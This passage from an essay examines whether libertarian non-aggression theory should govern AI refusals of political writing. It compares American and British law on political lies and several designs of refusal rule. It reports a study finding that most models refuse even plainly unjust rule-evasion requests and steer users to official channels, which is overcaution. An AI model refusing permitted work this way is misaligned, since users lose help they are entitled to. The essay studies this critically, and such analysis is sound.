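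Shiffrin's account of lying would suit a libertarian best, because it concerns what one person owes another, doesn't require anyone to add up losses, and doesn't assume that elections are legitimate. A libertarian could accept all of it as personal ethics, denounce whoever wrote the bribery story, and refuse to publish the story. He could also value shared knowledge without believing that anyone has a right to it.

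This is enough for someone who only wants to know what to think of the liar. The judgment comes entirely from another moral theory, though, because the non-aggression principle can't supply it. That wouldn't have troubled Rothbard, but it matters to anyone who tries to derive a complete refusal rule from the principle alone.

But moral condemnation doesn't settle the disagreement about force. Suppose a false polling date will make 4,000 people miss a vote, and forcibly blocking one sender's messages for a day would prevent this. A libertarian who follows Kinsella can agree that the false date is much worse than a fake $5 registration fee, but he still has to say that people may use force only against the fee. A critic who thinks votes deserve at least as much protection as $5 will reject that.

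## Comparing the line with the one courts draw

American courts, like Rothbard, usually allow people to tell political lies. Since 2012 they have struck down several laws against false statements under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Unlike him, they don't argue from property rights, and they allow more exceptions.

### The man who lied about a medal

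In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water-district board in Claremont, California, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never received it. He had also lied about playing hockey for the Detroit Red Wings, but only the lie about the medal was a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005. Alvarez pleaded guilty, appealed, and won in the Supreme Court in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

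The nine justices split three ways, as the opinions on FindLaw show. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, rejected the government's claim that false statements have no constitutional protection. Earlier rulings that seemed to support it had all involved "defamation, fraud, or some other legally cognizable harm", meaning a harm the law already recognises as grounds for a case. The Stolen Valor Act punished falsity alone. Kennedy saw no limit to the subjects Congress might add if it could punish lies about medals. He also thought the public had dealt with Alvarez adequately, since people ridiculed him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

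Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed that the Act was invalid but thought a narrower one might survive. He pointed out that most laws against lying have limits, such as requiring "proof of specific harm to identifiable victims".

Breyer meant that phrase as one of several ways to keep a law narrow, although it resembles the victim-centred view that an act is wrong only if it violates a particular person's rights. He also accepted laws against false reports of terrorist attacks, where the harm falls on the public. Kennedy likewise accepted laws against perjury because perjury threatens the integrity of court judgments, which nobody owns. Both opinions therefore recognise harms to the public that Rothbard's theory leaves out.

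Justice Alito and two other justices would have upheld the Act. He objected to the suggestion that Congress should punish only lies told for material gain. He argued that this would treat a dollar given to a homeless man who falsely claims to be a decorated veteran as more important than damage to the whole system of military honours. The same objection applies to Kinsella's theory of fraud, which counts a lie that gets $5 from a voter as fraud but not a lie that gets her vote.

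Congress took the suggestion anyway and passed the Stolen Valor Act of 2013. According to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, the act makes it a crime to lie about military service with the intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. That is much closer to fraud as Kinsella defines it, although the liar only has to intend the gain, not obtain it.

Even in his dissent, Alito thought it would be dangerous to let the state punish false statements about history, the social sciences and other matters of public concern, even where experts agree on the truth. This is the most important part of his dissent for political lies, and Breyer expressed a similar worry. The state probably couldn't punish the hospital claim under any of the three opinions.

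### Bans on false campaign statements

Ohio had a law against knowingly or recklessly making false statements about a candidate in order to affect an election. The invented bribery story would clearly have violated it. Anyone could complain to the state's elections commission. If a panel found probable cause, the full commission held a hearing, and a prosecutor could then take the case to court. A first offender faced up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine.

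The case that ended the law began in 2010, when Steven Driehaus, a congressman running for re-election, complained about Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. It had accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he voted for the Affordable Care Act, a law on health insurance. Whether that was true depended on how one read the Act, which is much harder to settle than whether a man has won a medal. The panel found probable cause. Driehaus lost his seat and dropped the complaint, but the group kept challenging the law. It told the trial court that it wasn't claiming a right to lie, only a right not to have the government judge the truth of its political statements.

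The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). In 1991 it had upheld Ohio's ban because it held that knowing falsehoods deserve no protection, but the Supreme Court had since rejected that view in *Alvarez*. The judges accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in honest elections, but struck down the law because it served that interest badly.

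The commission might not reach a final decision until after the vote, while an early finding of probable cause could damage a candidate who had told the truth. Ohio's own attorney general had told the Supreme Court that some people timed their complaints to make opponents spend the last days of a campaign defending themselves. The law provided no way to screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing. It also covered trivial lies, so a false statement about a candidate's shoe size was as punishable as one about his vote on health care.

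Driehaus also sued the group for defamation and lost that claim too, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case*.

North Carolina's 1931 law made it a crime to publish a "derogatory" report about a candidate while knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was true. In 2020 Josh Stein, running for attorney general, broadcast an advertisement saying that his opponent had left 1,500 rape kits untested. The opponent's supporters complained. The state elections board investigated for about eight months and recommended no charges, but a district attorney continued the case. Nearly two years after the complaint, a prosecutor told Stein's campaign that she planned to go to a grand jury.

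Stein's side sued. In *Juliette Grimmett v. Nancy Freeman* (2023, available on Justia), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, found the law probably unconstitutional. The law appeared to punish some true statements, because a person can make a true statement while being reckless about whether it is true.

The judges also objected that the law singled out candidates for protection, an objection that would apply even if it covered only lies. The law banned lies meant to wreck a candidate's campaign but allowed lies meant to wreck his marriage, as well as lies about celebrities, business owners and officials who weren't running for anything. Libel law exists to protect reputations, and that purpose doesn't explain why candidates should get special protection. The judges suspected that elected officials had banned the lies that threatened them most.

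Ohio's law failed partly because it covered too much speech and North Carolina's partly because it covered too little, which leaves a legislature very little room to ban campaign lies. Not everyone thinks the law requires this. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy had called the trial judge's earlier refusal to block North Carolina's law probably correct, because narrow criminal libel laws are generally constitutional. The Fourth Circuit also ruled at an early stage of the case, though it said it was difficult to imagine the challengers losing.

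### Lies that American law still punishes

The table compares the lies that American law punishes, or may punish, with the verdicts of the non-aggression principle.

| Lie | American law | Non-aggression principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, such as the donation letter about buses | Punishable | Mostly agrees, though Child thinks libertarians can't justify a ban |
| Defamation, such as the bribery story | The candidate can sue if the speaker knew the story was false or was reckless about it | Rothbard, Block and Kinsella permit it, but many libertarians don't |
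| Perjury | Punishable if the lie is material to the case | Agrees when the lie sends an innocent person to prison, at least for Kinsella and Tinsley |
| Impersonating an official | Punishable, even without financial loss | Agrees when the impostor gets property or entry to someone's home |
| False voting dates or methods | Probably punishable under a suitable law | Permits it on most readings |

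According to Breyer, fraud laws typically require a misrepresentation that matters, a victim who relied on it, and an actual injury. Applying Kinsella's questions about property, consent and knowledge would usually identify the same cases as fraud.

The law on impersonation covers more than Kinsella's theory does. A court may ask only whether the impostor deceived someone into acting differently. A man who poses as a police officer to learn where a witness lives takes nothing the witness owns, but he can still commit a crime. If changing what people do is enough, the sender of a false polling date has harmed the voters who stay at home.

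The hospital claim can also change what voters do, so courts need another reason to treat it differently from a false polling date. The best one is that a polling date is easy to check, so an official who punishes deliberate errors about it has few chances to favour his own party. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. The remark was an aside, so it doesn't settle whether every such law is valid.

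### The text-to-vote memes

The prosecution of Douglass Mackey came close to testing the point. Mackey, a Donald Trump supporter, had 51,000 Twitter followers under a false name by September 2016. In the week before the presidential election, he posted two images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a number, and reposted a third. In 2023 a jury convicted him of conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

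In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal. Section 241 of the federal criminal code applies only when two or more people conspire, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey had knowingly agreed with others to deprive people of their votes. The judges found that no reasonable jury could have concluded that he had. They did not hold that the First Amendment protected his posts.

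Prosecutors relied mainly on messages in a private Twitter group called the War Room, where members had discussed how to make such images convincing. Mackey belonged to the group, but he had posted nothing there for two weeks. The group was getting more than 600 messages a day, and only 12 messages concerned the scheme. There was no good evidence that he had seen any of those 12. He said he had found the images on 4chan, a public message board, and prosecutors didn't dispute that he had downloaded them from there.

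The Second Circuit assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 covers plots to trick people out of voting, so a future court could still rule either way. The judges also said that posting the images without an agreement with another person would not have been a crime under that section, even if Mackey had meant to stop people from voting. With AI, a user who once needed accomplices to write and spread thousands of false notices could now do it alone and fall outside the statute, though other laws might still cover him.

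The harm in Mackey's case was hard to establish too. About 5,000 people texted the number, but some may have been curious or joking, and roughly 98% of the 5,000 received an automatic reply saying the advertisement had nothing to do with the Clinton campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that his posts had caused anyone to miss the vote.

Rothbard also treated conspirators more severely than lone speakers. But in his theory, they have to be planning to invade someone's person or property. If a vote isn't property, Mackey would have done nothing punishable even if he had organised the whole scheme in the War Room.

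### Laws against election deepfakes

Several states have passed laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video, usually made with AI. The best-known court rulings on these laws concern California's. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which an imitation of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California then passed one law that allowed lawsuits over deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to block or label it.

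Kohls challenged both laws. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first one. He objected that it covered content merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects, a much broader category than defamation, and that it required satire to carry a label so large that it could ruin the joke. In August 2025 he struck down that law under the First Amendment. He also ruled against the law on platforms, because a federal statute generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

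Minnesota made some election deepfakes a crime, and in January 2025 a judge refused to block the law while a challenge went ahead. She didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. She found that Kohls, who had sued there too, faced no real threat from it because he labelled his videos as parody, and that a state legislator who had joined him had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. These rulings by trial judges don't bind courts in other states.

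The California ruling fits the earlier cases. Using AI to make a lie more convincing didn't remove its protection, and the judge still looked for a recognised harm and a narrow law. A deepfake of a candidate accepting a bribe could still be defamation, which Rothbard would also permit.

### How Britain punishes lies about candidates

Britain has punished some election lies since 1895. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, it is an offence to make a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct to affect the result. Speakers have a defence if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. The bribery story would break this law, but the hospital claim would not, because it concerns a policy.

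The best-known case involves Phil Woolas, a Labour politician who kept his seat in Parliament by 103 votes in May 2010. His leaflets suggested that his Liberal Democrat opponent was courting the support of violent extremists. That November, a special election court found that Woolas had made false statements without reasonable grounds for believing them. It cancelled the result and barred him from Parliament for three years. The High Court later overturned one of the findings because it thought the statement concerned his opponent's politics and not his character, but upheld the penalty.

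Successful cases are rare. No court had removed an MP for such a lie in the previous 99 years. In 2007 a London councillor, Miranda Grell, was convicted after telling voters that her opponent was a paedophile. In 2015 a court removed Lutfur Rahman, the mayor of Tower Hamlets, for several offences, including falsely presenting his rival as a racist. The same year, a Scottish court found that the MP Alistair Carmichael had lied about a leaked memo, but he kept his seat because it wasn't proved that the lie concerned his personal character or conduct.

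British law now also covers lies about the polling date. Since the Elections Act 2022, deceiving someone about how an election is run can count as undue influence, which is a crime.

This record is evidence that a law against political lies need not soon turn into general censorship. It is weaker evidence that such laws work, because few cases could mean either that the law deters liars or that people seldom enforce it. Britain also avoided one of Ohio's problems, since its courts can cancel a result when they rule after the vote, but that remedy is drastic because judges overrule the voters.

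### Distrust of government and Rothbard's property rights

Much of the American reasoning rests on distrust of government. Legal scholars call this a negative theory of free speech, because it protects speech to keep officials from abusing their power, whether or not the speech has value. Kennedy could therefore protect Alvarez's lie while calling it contemptible.

American history gives good reasons for the distrust. Under the Sedition Act of 1798, prosecutors charged Thomas Cooper with libelling President John Adams. One of his supposed lies was that the country had a standing army. Justice Samuel Chase told the jury that this was false, because the Constitution lets Congress fund an army for only two years at a time. Cooper went to prison partly for an opinion about what counts as a standing army.

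Rothbard distrusted government more than any of these judges did, but his defence of lying doesn't depend on that distrust. If a court never made mistakes about the truth and never favoured a party, the argument from distrust would be much weaker, and the court could safely punish someone for telling the bribery story. Rothbard would still object, because the candidate would still not own his reputation.

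A judge who relies on distrust can also allow a law against false polling dates while rejecting one against false economic forecasts, whereas Rothbard's argument leads to the same conclusion about both laws.

The two arguments also apply to different people. Under Rothbard's, no one may silence a liar by force, including a private court or a security guard. The First Amendment limits the government. A private AI developer that declines to write the bribery story isn't fining or jailing anyone, so the reasons Ohio shouldn't prosecute the user aren't reasons for the developer to write the story for him. A developer may misjudge what is true or favour one party, and this would matter more if a few companies' systems did most of the country's writing, but that worry needs a separate argument.

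The distrust of government would apply again if a state ordered developers to refuse whatever its officials considered false, because the officials would be controlling political speech through a company. Users might never find out which refusals the state had ordered.

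## Deciding whether to help with what the principle permits

A developer complies with Rothbard's version of the non-aggression principle whether its AI system writes the invented bribery story or declines to, since neither choice uses force and the developer may decide what to produce with its own computers.

A contract could narrow this freedom to refuse. Suppose a company sells $20 subscriptions by promising that its system will write any lawful political text, although it has already decided to refuse much of it. On Kinsella's theory, this is fraud, because the customers paid on a condition that the company knew it wouldn't meet. If the company publishes its refusal rule before it takes anyone's money, it may refuse as much as it likes.

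### The missing premise

Getting from "the principle permits this" to "an AI should write it" requires the premise that an AI should refuse only aggression. That premise is a design choice, and a developer needs reasons to make it.

The principle alone couldn't guide an AI even if all libertarians agreed about what it forbids. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI guided by moral rules must be able to judge how good a choice almost any action would be. The non-aggression principle forbids aggression but doesn't rank the remaining actions. A system asked for the bribery story could write it, decline, ask for evidence, or offer to criticise the candidate's real record. None of these is aggression, so the system needs another standard to choose between them.

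D'Alessandro also warns against trusting any moral rule too far. People can be no more confident in an AI's conduct than they are that its rules are correct, that its training instilled them, and that it can apply them to real cases or at least approximate the result. If a developer were 90% sure of each of four such conditions, and they were independent, it should be only about 66% sure of them all. D'Alessandro is concerned with catastrophes such as human extinction, so his argument that safety should come before morality doesn't settle what to do about a fake news story.

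### Proposals to build rights into AI

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) comes close to the premise without adopting it. It proposes that AI systems should respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, starting with widely accepted ones such as the rights to life and property. A system would predict which of its possible plans violate these rights and discard those plans before acting. A plan would count as a violation if a designated adjudication system, similar to a court, would judge it to be one.

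Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal differs from Rothbard's theory because judges and international agreements would settle what the rights contain. They could recognise a right to privacy, for instance, even if no libertarian could derive it from property. Bajgar and Horenovsky also expect that their limits may need to be combined with positive goals and other safety precautions. An AI built on their proposal therefore wouldn't have to help with everything that violates no right.

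Weissmueller (2026), in *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, is more openly libertarian and urges people to train powerful AI systems "to be more libertarian". But this is a journalist's argument prompted by a dispute over military uses of AI, not a worked-out rule for refusing requests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of people who mainly want to fill their homes with paperclips, and argues that under liberal norms their neighbours should leave them alone. He uses the example to think about how humans and AI systems with different values should treat each other.

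People in online discussions have suggested building AI around the non-aggression principle or around respect for self-determination. These are passing comments, and they don't necessarily support the permissive reading. One contributor, for example, expected an AI that respected self-determination to refuse to write propaganda.

### Reasons to refuse only aggression

A developer might adopt the premise to make its system predictable. Users could work out that the system would write both the speech against the mayor and the hospital claim, without guessing at the developer's tastes. The system would be less predictable where libertarians disagree, as they do about the posts that urge a crowd to attack election workers. The developer would have to choose a theory of incitement and tell users which one.

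The premise could also help a system stay neutral between parties, since the system wouldn't have to decide whether a campaign's claims were true. Under a ban on falsehood, the system might refuse one party more often even if the developer applied the ban evenly. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made less accurate statements, and users' requests could show the same pattern. If 30% of one party's requests and 20% of the other's contained falsehoods, the system would refuse the first party one and a half times as often, and that party would probably call the system biased.

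A rule against aggression could still favour one side on the school levy if the developer considered taxation a form of aggression.

Distrust of AI companies is a better argument. If a few firms' systems do much of a country's writing, their refusals could shape what people are able to say. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 models on 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule, and collected more than 23,000 responses. Most models strongly tended to refuse, even when the rule was plainly unjust or absurd, or came from someone with no right to impose it. They often advised users to go through official channels instead. Grok helped much more often, but it was much worse at recognising good rules that people shouldn't evade.

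Although the test wasn't about propaganda, it suggests that broad refusals can favour whoever makes the rules, which should worry someone who wants a leaflet against a censorship law. But the researchers want models with better moral judgement rather than a narrower rule, and a system that checked only whether an act was aggression would need very little judgement.

AI could also give people without staff a better chance to persuade others. A sitting mayor may have a press office, while her challenger writes speeches after work. If a speechwriter charges $2,000 and a chatbot costs $20 a month, the challenger gains far more from the chatbot than the mayor does. This is a strong reason to help with the one-sided speech.

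A rich candidate's ability to hire a liar is a poor reason for an AI to help with the bribery story, because it doesn't entitle a poorer candidate to the same help for free. In a chapter of *Ethics in Politics*, edited by Crookston, Killoren and Trerise (2017), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer considers a similar complaint, that it would be unfair for some lawyers to refuse to help guilty clients escape punishment while others agree. He points out that the police catch some criminals and miss others, and that nobody wants to fix this by giving all criminals an equal chance of getting away.

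### Helping with someone else's wrong

Huemer mainly asks whether a lawyer may pursue a result he knows is unjust. He begins with the example of Sally, whose friend Joe confesses to six murders and asks where to hide the latest body. Sally keeps his secret and gives him useful advice on avoiding the police. Most people think this is terribly wrong, and Huemer concludes that people shouldn't cause or allow serious injustice unless they have a special reason. Sally behaves even worse if Joe pays her $20,000 for her help.

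Lawyers usually answer that serving the client is their job. Huemer replies that killing people is a hit man's job, so an act isn't justified just because it is part of someone's job. Lawyers can add that they work within a system that generally reaches just results. Huemer thinks this puts too much faith in the system, since a skilled lawyer sometimes gets a dangerous client acquitted. An AI that writes the bribery story has less of an excuse than the lawyer, because a prosecutor answers the lawyer in front of a judge and jury, while voters may read the story before anyone has answered it.

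Rothbard held that a libel violates nobody's rights, so he could object that Huemer's point about injustice doesn't apply to it. But he called false libels grossly immoral, and anyone who agrees with him will find it hard to explain why knowingly writing one for somebody else is innocent. Because he kept rights and morals separate, he also couldn't complain about a developer that refused, on moral grounds, to help write one.

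Huemer's principle may demand too much of a developer. It requires Sally to report Joe as well as refuse to help him, so a developer that learned of the bribery story might have to warn the candidate. Users' privacy is a good reason not to disclose their requests to outsiders, and Huemer allows other moral reasons to outweigh the principle. But a developer that relies on the principle still has to explain why it refuses to help without also warning the candidate.

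Often the system won't have enough information to determine whether the story is false. Huemer doesn't think uncertainty lets a lawyer ignore justice. He rejects the common practice of avoiding the question of a client's guilt, comparing it to driving with closed eyes down a street where children may be playing. An AI system could at least ask the user for evidence that the candidate took bribes.

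Some doubt will remain after the user has answered. Suppose that wrongly refusing an honest reporter is *k* times as bad as helping a liar. The system should then refuse when

chance that the story is a lie > *k* / (*k* + 1)

Huemer supposes, as an illustration, that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting nine guilty people go free. With *k* = 9, the system would refuse only if it were more than 90% sure that the user was lying. But a wrongful refusal would harm the reporter far less than a wrongful conviction, since she can write the story herself. A *k* of 1 may therefore be closer to the truth, which would lower the threshold to 50%.

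The scale of AI writing makes complicity more serious. Suppose the contractor wants each of his thousand invented citizens to post five times a day. A person writing ten posts an hour would produce 80 in eight hours, so the contractor would have to find 63 people willing to write the 5,000 daily posts, any of whom might quit or talk to a journalist. An AI system removes that obstacle, although it doesn't give the contractor an audience.

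### Whether it matters that someone else will write it

A developer can reply that refusing is pointless because the user will get the text elsewhere. This is sometimes true, and apparently was in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

The reply affects how much good a refusal does, which is roughly

harm prevented = harm of the text × chance that the user can't replace it

Suppose a campaign built on the bribery story has an expected harm of $40,000. If the user has a 95% chance of getting an equally good story from another system, refusing prevents only $2,000 of expected harm, but the developer loses almost nothing by refusing. Refusing might also prevent more harm than that, because the replacement could be slower or less convincing.

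If this reply excused helping, a hit man could excuse himself by saying that his client would have hired somebody else, and Sally by saying that Joe would have found advice in a crime novel. Few people would think either of them innocent. Someone who judges acts only by their results has to take the excuse more seriously, because in those cases the help may have changed nothing.

The complaint against refusing is also weaker if the user can easily get the bribery story from another system, because he then loses very little when this one declines. Huemer argues similarly that a lawyer who turns down a case doesn't violate the defendant's right to counsel, since the defendant can hire someone else. And if every developer supplies the story because the others would, their own decisions make it true that the user could get it elsewhere.

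### Brennan's case for lying to voters

The argument about complicity assumes that the lie is wrong. Jason Brennan thinks that lying to badly informed voters can be right, and perhaps a duty. He begins with an axe murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his intended victims are hiding in your basement. Nearly everyone thinks you may lie to him.

In his 2014 sketch for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan replaces the murderer with an evil wizard who asks you where his lost wand is. The wizard wants to curse the land with famine and disease. In later versions he wants to make the economy collapse, and then only to make governments adopt stupid policies that hurt people, but lying to him still seems right.

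Other wizards want to cast a spell that leads to good government, but they have written down a harmful one, and nobody can convince them of their mistake. They ask you to carry the scroll to the fire where the spell takes effect. Brennan thinks you should promise to deliver it and then secretly substitute the right spell.

His 2017 chapter in Crookston and colleagues' collection replaces the wizards with voters and the spell with an election. He cites research showing that voters mostly try to support the national interest but know little about politics. In surveys of basic political knowledge in America, the best-informed quarter did fairly well, the middle half did about as well as chance, and the bottom quarter did worse than chance. In this analogy, a politician who promises these voters a harmful trade policy and then doesn't carry it out is like someone who substitutes the right spell.

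Brennan claims that a politician may lie to voters under the same conditions as to anyone else, when the lie prevents a serious wrong to other people. The lie may still be wrong if an honest method would work equally well. He doesn't defend most real political lies, which he thinks politicians tell for their own benefit.

A libertarian who considers taxation robbery could use this argument to defend the hospital claim. On this view, voters who are about to approve the tax are about to have their neighbours robbed, and if the neighbours may use force to defend themselves, a lie seems mild. The argument fits the bribery story less well. Brennan accepts that someone hiding Jews may deceive a friendly resistance member standing at the door among SS agents, because the lie doesn't harm him. The bribery story does harm the candidate, who may have done nothing wrong.

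Critics object that politicians would misuse the theory because they easily persuade themselves that a self-serving lie protects the public. Brennan replies that a theory can be true even if people apply it badly, just as physics explains where a baseball will land even though a fielder who tried to solve the equations would never catch it.

This is a reasonable defence of a moral theory, but it doesn't help anyone write a refusal rule. Like the fielder's method, a refusal rule is for use in the moment, when a request arrives. To approve a lie on Brennan's grounds, the AI system would have to judge that a policy was seriously harmful, that the lie would stop it, and that the truth would not. It would usually have to base these judgments on a campaign's description of its opponents. Brennan says most voters cling to their beliefs and look for evidence that confirms them, and campaign workers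 probably do the same.

The theory also looks worse when both sides use it. Suppose 100 campaigns each sincerely believe that a lie will prevent a serious wrong, and 60 of them are right. If all the lies are equally effective, the 40 mistaken campaigns cancel out two-thirds of the good that the others do, so the public hears 100 lies and gets the net benefit of 20.

Brennan answers the related worry that voters will punish the liars and elect people who give them what they want. He thinks voters rarely notice, since most can't name a single congressional candidate in their district. But voters can stop trusting politicians without catching a particular lie. LSE's *Is Truth a Political Luxury?* describes voters who, after decades of spin, assume that politicians care only about the effects of what they say. An honest candidate who warns these voters about a harmful policy will have trouble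 convincing them, which gives her a reason to lie too.

### Deceiving the user and writing for the user

A user who asks an AI system for the bribery story knows that he invented the bribes, so the system doesn't deceive him. He will present them as true himself. The system is more like a ghostwriter, and any responsibility it has comes from helping someone else lie.

If a voter asks a chatbot when the polls open and it gives her the wrong date because its developer wants her to miss the vote, the developer is using the system to lie to her. On Kinsella's theory, this is fraud if she paid for accurate answers. If the chatbot is free, the lie is probably no more fraudulent than the text messages with the wrong date, and a system that refused only aggression could tell it.

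This is a strong reason not to use the principle as an AI's only rule. People ask chatbots questions because they don't know the answers, so they are unlikely to notice a lie. A developer could sensibly forbid its system to deceive users while giving it more freedom in what it drafts for them. The system could then help a novelist write a villain who lies about polling dates, but it could not lie to users who ask for the date, since none of them needs a false answer.

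A chatbot that a campaign uses to talk to voters falls between these cases. The campaign pays for it, but the chatbot writes each claim in reply to a particular voter, often with nobody at the campaign reading it first. This goes well beyond ghostwriting, so the rule for conversations with users should also cover the voter.

### One answer and a rule for every answer

An AI's rule for refusing requests matters much more than any single refusal because it covers every similar request. If a thousand hired writers judge requests differently, some of their mistakes will offset one another, but an AI used by millions of people can repeat the same mistake in every conversation.

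Huemer doubts that a lawyer should decide by asking what would happen if all lawyers did the same, because a lawyer doesn't control the others. An AI developer does control how every copy of its own system responds, so it has to add up the results. Huemer's objection still applies to the developer's competitors, because it doesn't control them and they may go on writing whatever it refuses.

As a made-up example, suppose a system gets one million requests for political writing in a month, and 30,000 of them include a statement the user knows is false. The developer adds a ban on known falsehoods. The system then refuses 24,000 of the dishonest requests (80%) and mistakenly refuses 19,400 of the 970,000 honest ones (2%).

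Some users will get what they want elsewhere. The table shows the result if liars and honest users are equally persistent, and if liars are more persistent.

| | 70% of both groups go elsewhere | 80% of liars and 50% of honest users go elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest texts prevented | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| Honest texts lost | 5,820 | 9,700 |
| Honest texts lost per dishonest text prevented | 0.8 | 2.0 |

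If liars and honest writers are equally likely to try another system, the share who do so doesn't change the last row. If 95% did, the ban would prevent fewer lies and block less honest writing, in the same proportion. So "someone else will write it" is a good argument against the ban only if liars are more persistent. They may well be, since a propagandist with a contract has more reason to try a second system than a volunteer who wanted one leaflet.

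The developer has to decide whether preventing one lie is worth losing two honest texts. It might accept that loss to prevent false polling dates, but not to prevent disputed forecasts about hospitals. It could also reduce the loss by making the system more accurate. If the system wrongly refused 1% of honest requests instead of 2%, the ratios of honest texts lost to lies prevented would fall to 0.4 and 1.0.

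### Four refusal rules compared

The table shows how a system that knew the facts would answer the six requests under four rules. The second and third rules each add a ban to the one before, and the fourth is independent of the others.

| Request | Refuse only aggression | Also refuse known falsehood | Also refuse hidden authorship at scale | Refuse all political persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
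| True, one-sided speech against the mayor | Writes | Writes | Writes | Refuses |
| Invented bribery story | Writes, unless defamation counts as aggression | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Donation letter with a false claim | Refuses if the lie is fraud | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Wrong polling date | Writes on most readings | Refuses | Refuses | Unclear, since a date isn't an argument |
| Call to attack election workers | Depends on the theory of incitement | Depends on the theory of incitement | Depends on the theory of incitement | Refuses |
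| Thousand invented citizens | Refuses if the accounts trespass on a platform | Refuses the false life stories, but may write the opinions | Refuses | Refuses |

Refusing to help with known falsehoods makes the biggest difference. It covers the bribery story and the polling date, which most libertarian theories of aggression permit, and it doesn't affect the speech against the mayor. In practice it would mostly stop users who admitted that they were lying or couldn't answer a simple question about their evidence. It would also need an exception for fiction and obvious satire.

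A ban on false statements misses people who mislead with true ones. Huemer imagines a professor who wants to ruin a colleague's chance of a permanent post. The professor writes that the colleague comes to class sober at least 80% of the time, which is true, but he knows the colleague is always sober. A campaign could use the same trick on the candidate, and a system that only checked facts would help it. A developer could extend the ban to statements meant to create a specific false belief, but would have to be careful, because almost any one-sided speech leaves a favourable impression that the full facts would weaken.

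A ban on helping to hide authorship matters mainly for the ministry's contractor. He could drop the life stories and ask for a thousand short opinions, each of which some real supporter might hold. He would still deceive readers by presenting them as the views of a thousand people. The ban has to allow ordinary ghostwriting and anonymous writing by a real person, such as a council employee who is afraid of her boss, so it should apply only to invented speakers and false numbers of supporters. A determined contractor could still split the job between several accounts.

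An AI that refuses all political persuasion doesn't have to judge whether anything is true, but its developer must still decide what counts as political. A leaflet about measles could qualify in a town that is arguing over vaccination. The rule would also deny the challenger help with her speech, while the mayor would still have a press office. These drawbacks are hard to justify when narrower bans already cover the lies the rule is meant to stop. The rule may also fail to stop someone from spreading the wrong polling date, since a false date may not count as persuasion.

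The third rule fits the arguments about complicity best, because it allows honest persuasion and rules out most of the deception. But neither of its added bans covers the posts against election workers, which may contain no lies and appear under the author's real name. To refuse them, a developer that followed Rothbard on incitement would have to adopt a broader theory of responsibility or ban calls to violence separately.

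## Comparing developers' rules with what their models do

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse some political writing that the non-aggression principle permits, but neither refuses all political persuasion. They differ most over honest campaigning, which OpenAI restricts when a user targets particular people or produces messages in bulk. Anthropic mostly restricts deception.

### OpenAI's limits on targeting and scale

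OpenAI publishes rules for its customers and, separately, the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids the models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups, and customers cannot override this rule. The models may still write political content for a broad audience, whichever party it favours.

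For example, a model may write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice. It should not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic worries to stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain. Both would break the rule even if every sentence in them were accurate.

In a harder example, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate, but nothing tailored to him. If the model tailored its answer, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The model can't detect such impostors, so the father gets a weaker answer than he asked for.

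OpenAI says it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive. Tailoring policy arguments to the recipient made them little more persuasive in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but preying on a neighbour's insecurities may work differently.

The rules for customers are broader. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 bans deceit, impersonation and defamation. It also bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. Read literally, the ban on campaigning would cover the true speech against the mayor.

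OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows this ban to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use the system to summarise polls, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts and posts at scale, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages adapted for different groups break the rule even if a person checks each one first. The article also bans fake endorsements and fake letters from voters. OpenAI limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

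Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the formal ban on campaigning was stricter than the company's public statement about the elections. The help article resolves most of that conflict but leaves an odd boundary. The mayor's challenger may have the system draft a speech for her to read aloud, but may not have it turn the same speech into 50,000 emails. An honest fundraising email would probably break the rule too.

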